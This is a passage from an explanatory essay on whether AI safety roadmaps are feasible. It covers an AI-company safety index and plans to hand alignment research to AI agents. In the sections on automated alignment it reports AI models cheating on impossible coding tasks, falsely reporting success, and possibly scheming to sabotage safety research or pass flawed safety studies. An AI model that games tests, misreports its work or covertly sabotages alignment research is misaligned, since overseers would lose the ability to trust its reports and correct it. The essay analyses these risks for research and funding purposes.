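| Z.ai | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies. These companies scored higher because of their research and their support for outsiders, so their grades are not evidence of better plans. A company could raise its grade by publishing more papers while its plan for superintelligent systems stayed as vague as before.

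One reviewer criticised companies that rely mainly on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention". This objection applies to the invented roadmap, whose third stage detects deception and whose fourth is supposed to prevent harm. Refusing to release a deceptive model would be a form of prevention, but only if the company kept its promise to do so. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Leaders of three of these companies have said they would support a pause if their rivals stopped too, but none will stop first. Dalrymple's model predicts the same behaviour from players who expect the others to race.

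### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" on the institute's website. In a different area, the index also gives companies credit for endorsing one of the institute's own projects, a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

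The panel's views probably affect how low the grades are. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. No company could show this by testing alone, because it would need about 300 million years of operation without an accident to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need an argument based on understanding the system, such as the proofs Dalrymple hoped for. A reviewer who applied Russell's standard strictly would fail every company, including one whose plan was much better than the rest.

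Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model. This may be a fair objection to some of the other grades, but it is weaker on existential safety, since a company can publish a strategy for superintelligent systems regardless of how it releases its models.

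The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, so it often cannot tell whether a company is doing little or disclosing little, and that it cannot check what companies report. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The finding about missing strategies is still useful, because readers can check for themselves whether a company has published one. The difference between a D and an F is harder to interpret, especially when nobody outside the institute can see how much the experts disagreed.

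Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He said more than half of the companies had answered it, though hardly any were interested at first. That suggests they care about their grades, but it doesn't show that they have better plans.

### What the reviews measured

None of the three reviews estimated a programme's feasibility.

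| Review | What the judges assessed | What they would also need for feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on MIRI | The quality of five results, and how much the finished theory would help | The chance of finishing the theory in time |
| ARIA on its own programme | Whether one stage still needed special funding | The chance that the other stages would lead to the final goal |
| The Future of Life Institute on nine companies | Published strategies, research and internal controls | The chance that any of the strategies would work |

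Good papers are a form of early success, which is weak evidence about stage four of the invented roadmap. Relevance is closer to what the funder needs. But to answer Dewey's question about the roadmap, she would have to say how much a working deception detector would help make a superintelligent system safe, and she could not do that without choosing a meaning for "use this". The existence of a plan helps her least, because the roadmap is already a plan. A panel might give the roadmap a C for its detailed first stage or an F for its last line, and she could not tell from either grade how likely the roadmap was to work.

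It is also difficult to find out afterwards whether such reviewers judged well. In 2016 a critic of MIRI bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable than its first. He lost, but the bet was about a funder's opinion, so it did not test the theory. Soares had offered a better test when he set MIRI the very ambitious target of producing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. Each reviewer could have written down a probability in 2016 that MIRI would succeed and compared it with the result in 2020, when MIRI had not met the target.

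## Plans that leave the last stage to AI systems

ARIA dropped part of its programme because it expected other developers' AI systems to do that work. Some AI companies similarly hope that AI systems will complete the last stage of alignment. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and restated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

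Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a typical version of the plan:

1. Build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that they are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of their own.
2. Use these agents to help show that the next, more capable generation is safe, then repeat, giving the agents more of the research each time.
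3. Hand over the main responsibility once the agents do every relevant task better than people.

In the invented roadmap, stage four would change from "use this to make superintelligent systems safe" to "have AI systems work out how to use this".

### Whether delegation counts as a method

The funder can ask her usual two questions about this new stage. The researchers proposing it can say that they would first train research agents and test them, but they probably can't say how they would know that the agents had finished.

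Delegating an open problem to an AI system is a real method, much like hiring a talented researcher. The funder can check how often the system solves similar problems, and she can recognise a solution. She can do neither if the problem hasn't been formulated. The system might propose its own criterion of success, but someone would still have to judge whether it was the right one. So a plan that relies on AI to work out the last stage leaves that stage unformulated and adds the unstated step of making the research agents trustworthy.

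Some critics doubt that a right criterion exists. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human intentions conflict and change over time, and that AI itself may change them. The paper also cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will always behave as required. But those proofs concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. A developer needs an argument for only one system, and could design that system to be easier to analyse.

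Großmann's point about intentions is more useful to a funder. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the outcome, they can call any bad result "misaligned", and nobody can test a claim of alignment. Whoever delegates stage four should therefore write down the intended result before the AI systems start work.

### How much research AI already does

Supporters of the plan can point to how quickly AI systems are taking over research work. In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), with estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

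| Research task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% over the same period |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. OpenAI's September estimates also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are the ones most like stage four. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

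Anthropic also reported that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

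Agents have done much worse on questions without a clearly defined answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of AI usage to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on datasets too small to give conclusive results. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

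When the researchers repeated one of the two tests with a different model, that model failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have released stronger models since the summer. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said agents had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

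### When checking is easier than producing

The plan also assumes that people can check a solution more easily than they can find one. Mathematics is the best example. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts with new results on 372 unsolved problems. They came from the internal model behind OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result.

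A 9% success rate is excellent if people can discard the other 91% with little effort. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some of the manuscripts still contained errors, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the company withdrew three of them within a day. A single sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, but somebody found it quickly and it harmed nobody.

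A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Mathematicians had already stated the problems that OpenAI's model solved, but nobody has stated a theorem that would complete stage four.

Outside mathematics, checking can be the harder part. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. More encouragingly, Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. Their agents had to send drafts to these reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI systems could therefore recognise weak research that they could not repair, at least when the weaknesses were ordinary, such as too little data.

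The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the strongest case for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and he bases much of it on how people evaluate different kinds of research. In some work, they only have to check whether a number improves, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science has no single number, but people can catch many mistakes through experiments and mathematics. Relativity belongs in this category because others could test its predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing.

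Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, so AI systems should be able to take it over as they might take over biology. They could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part of alignment research. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, since they can't automate most valuable work without it. But they might solve the problem too late to help with alignment.

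### Why one generation might help to align the next

Carlsmith proposes an intermediate goal called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligent system would itself count as an alignment MVP, so the intermediate goal is at least as feasible as building that system without AI help, and it may be much easier. Once people reached it, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research.

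This is a good reason to aim for an alignment MVP first, but reaching it would not guarantee the rest. Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot", and he takes several ways it could fail seriously:

- No amount of research at the level of human experts may be enough.
- The AI systems may be scheming and sabotage the work.
- People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad.
- The field may be too young to provide enough examples and expert feedback for training.
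- Companies may not give the work enough time, computing power or staff.

The third problem already arises in human research. Carlsmith asks who would decide what counts as expert-level work when experts disagree, as Open Philanthropy's advisers did about MIRI.

There is some evidence on the last problem too. In August, OpenAI tightened the security rules for work on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Slowing down one model gives alignment researchers more time only if the company doesn't move just as fast with another.

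### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The agents might find no solution, in which case the company would know it had failed. Or they might produce a convincing but wrong solution, and the company would release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

More capable agents could succeed more often and still be more likely to produce a convincing mistake. Suppose a company's agents have a 60% chance of finding a real solution, a 25% chance of reporting failure, and a 15% chance of producing a convincing mistake. If they present a solution, the chance that it is wrong is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. More capable agents might find a real solution 70% of the time, report failure 5% of the time, and produce a convincing mistake 25% of the time. The chance that a solution they presented was wrong would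 then be 0.25 / 0.95, or 26%.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect convincing mistakes. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Instead, they run honesty tests or study models trained to misbehave, then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system.

AI mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that no person can follow. Some current mistakes are easier to see. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Developers have replaced both models, and most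 research tasks are possible. But nobody knows whether stage four is possible, so a funder should care how agents behave on impossible tasks.

Many results may also share one mistake. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Each safety study clears an honest system 90% of the time and a scheming one 50% of the time. The middle column of the table shows what the company should believe after a run of favourable studies if the studies are independent. The last column shows what it should believe if there is a 10% chance that all the studies rely on a false assumption that would lead them to clear any system.

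| Studies, all favourable | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they may share a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 20 | Less than 0.001% | 32% |

Twenty favourable results are more worrying than five if the studies may share an assumption. Working tests would have raised about two false alarms in twenty studies of an honest system, so twenty favourable results suggest that the tests can't return an unfavourable one. AI agents could easily produce twenty studies in a day, and copies of one model would probably share many assumptions.

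### Replies to these objections

Human researchers make systematic errors and share assumptions too. Most physicists of the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues accept the comparison but think the problem will be worse when AI systems do the research. They also point out that physicists had time to correct themselves, whereas a developer might release a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

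Supporters can answer that the early generations will be too weak for a mistake to be catastrophic, so people can learn from mistakes. This is a fair reply for the first few handovers, but it is weaker for the later ones, when the systems are more capable and people understand less of their work. Small risks also accumulate. If each handover had a 98% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all twenty in a series of twenty were sound would be about 67%.

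Another reply is that developers can train agents to make the difficult judgements well. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that are easier for people, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues regard both approaches as promising but unsolved. Existing tests are a poor guide if they don't measure honesty, and the methods for breaking down judgements lack a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors may be correlated.

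A company could also rely on a few decisive experiments instead of thousands of studies, which would make shared assumptions easier to find. But if an agent chose the experiments, people would have to trust its choice. These replies show that the objections raise research problems that may have solutions. Companies would need those solutions before the later handovers, when they could no longer check the work themselves.

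### Formulating problems as the bottleneck

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute separates the work that AI is taking over from the work that holds alignment back. He divides research tasks into four kinds and forecasts when AI will be able to do each. The last column of the table shows where the invented roadmap needs each kind of task.

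| Kind of task | Africa's forecast | Where the roadmap needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified experiment | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | Most of stage one, a first attempt at stage two, and tests on planted lies |
| Open-ended technical work in a known field | Projects of about a week by mid-2027 | Adapting the method if it fails on a frontier model |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | No big change within 18 months | A criterion for deception in general, and a meaning for "use this" |
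| Deciding which research matters | Probably last | Judging whether a deception detector would be enough |

The tasks in OpenAI's figures mostly resemble those in the first two rows. An agent that can watch a training run for problems could probably do much of the routine work in stage one. Improving a detector's score on planted lies is even better suited to AI, because agents have already outperformed experts on some tasks with a fixed score. The two research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used were closer to the second row. The agents failed even though the questions were already formulated, so tasks in the third row may be even harder.

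Africa reports that three of his team's five agendas had not found the right precise questions. He thinks AI might help researchers find them roughly twice as fast by suggesting formulations for them to judge. He says the numerical evidence is thin and that a new way of checking alignment claims could suddenly change his estimate. He is one of Kirgis's co-authors, so the two papers are not entirely independent evidence.

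If he is right, the funder of the invented roadmap will soon be paying people for stage one work that agents could do cheaply, while nobody works on what stage four means. Africa recommends that alignment funders stop paying for routine technical work and support people who are good at formulating problems and choosing directions.

### Observations to make before relying on the plan

Researchers can learn more about whether this plan could work before a superintelligent system exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that use questions with known answers, and the second, third and fourth rows below are based on these experiments.

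| Test | Result that would raise confidence | Result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors grade agents' answers to many open-ended research questions | The agents answer most of them, including questions about alignment | New models still do the engineering well and miss the point |
| Researchers plant errors in a large body of AI-written studies | Reviewers with AI help find nearly all of them, even an error that many studies share | Reviewers approve the studies |
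| Agents predict the results of completed research they have not seen | They are right about as often as they expect, even when the results depend on one another | They are most overconfident about related results |
| Non-experts use AI help to judge specialised work | Their verdicts match the experts' | They become more confident but no more accurate |
| Researchers give agents impossible tasks | The agents report that they cannot do them | The agents claim success |
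| Agents propose a criterion for deception | It predicts something surprising that experiments confirm | Experts cannot agree whether any of the proposals is right |

A company should decide in advance which results would make it change the plan, because afterwards it could explain away almost any of them. Good results in the first five rows would justify giving agents more of the work on stages one to three. Only the last row bears directly on whether AI can formulate a problem. Researchers could also test that ability by training a model only on texts from before 1936 and asking it what Hilbert should have meant by a "procedure". Failure would mean little, because the model would have much less to learn from than a modern one. If it arrived at a definition like Church's or Turing's, the funder would have good reason to think that AI could help with stage four.
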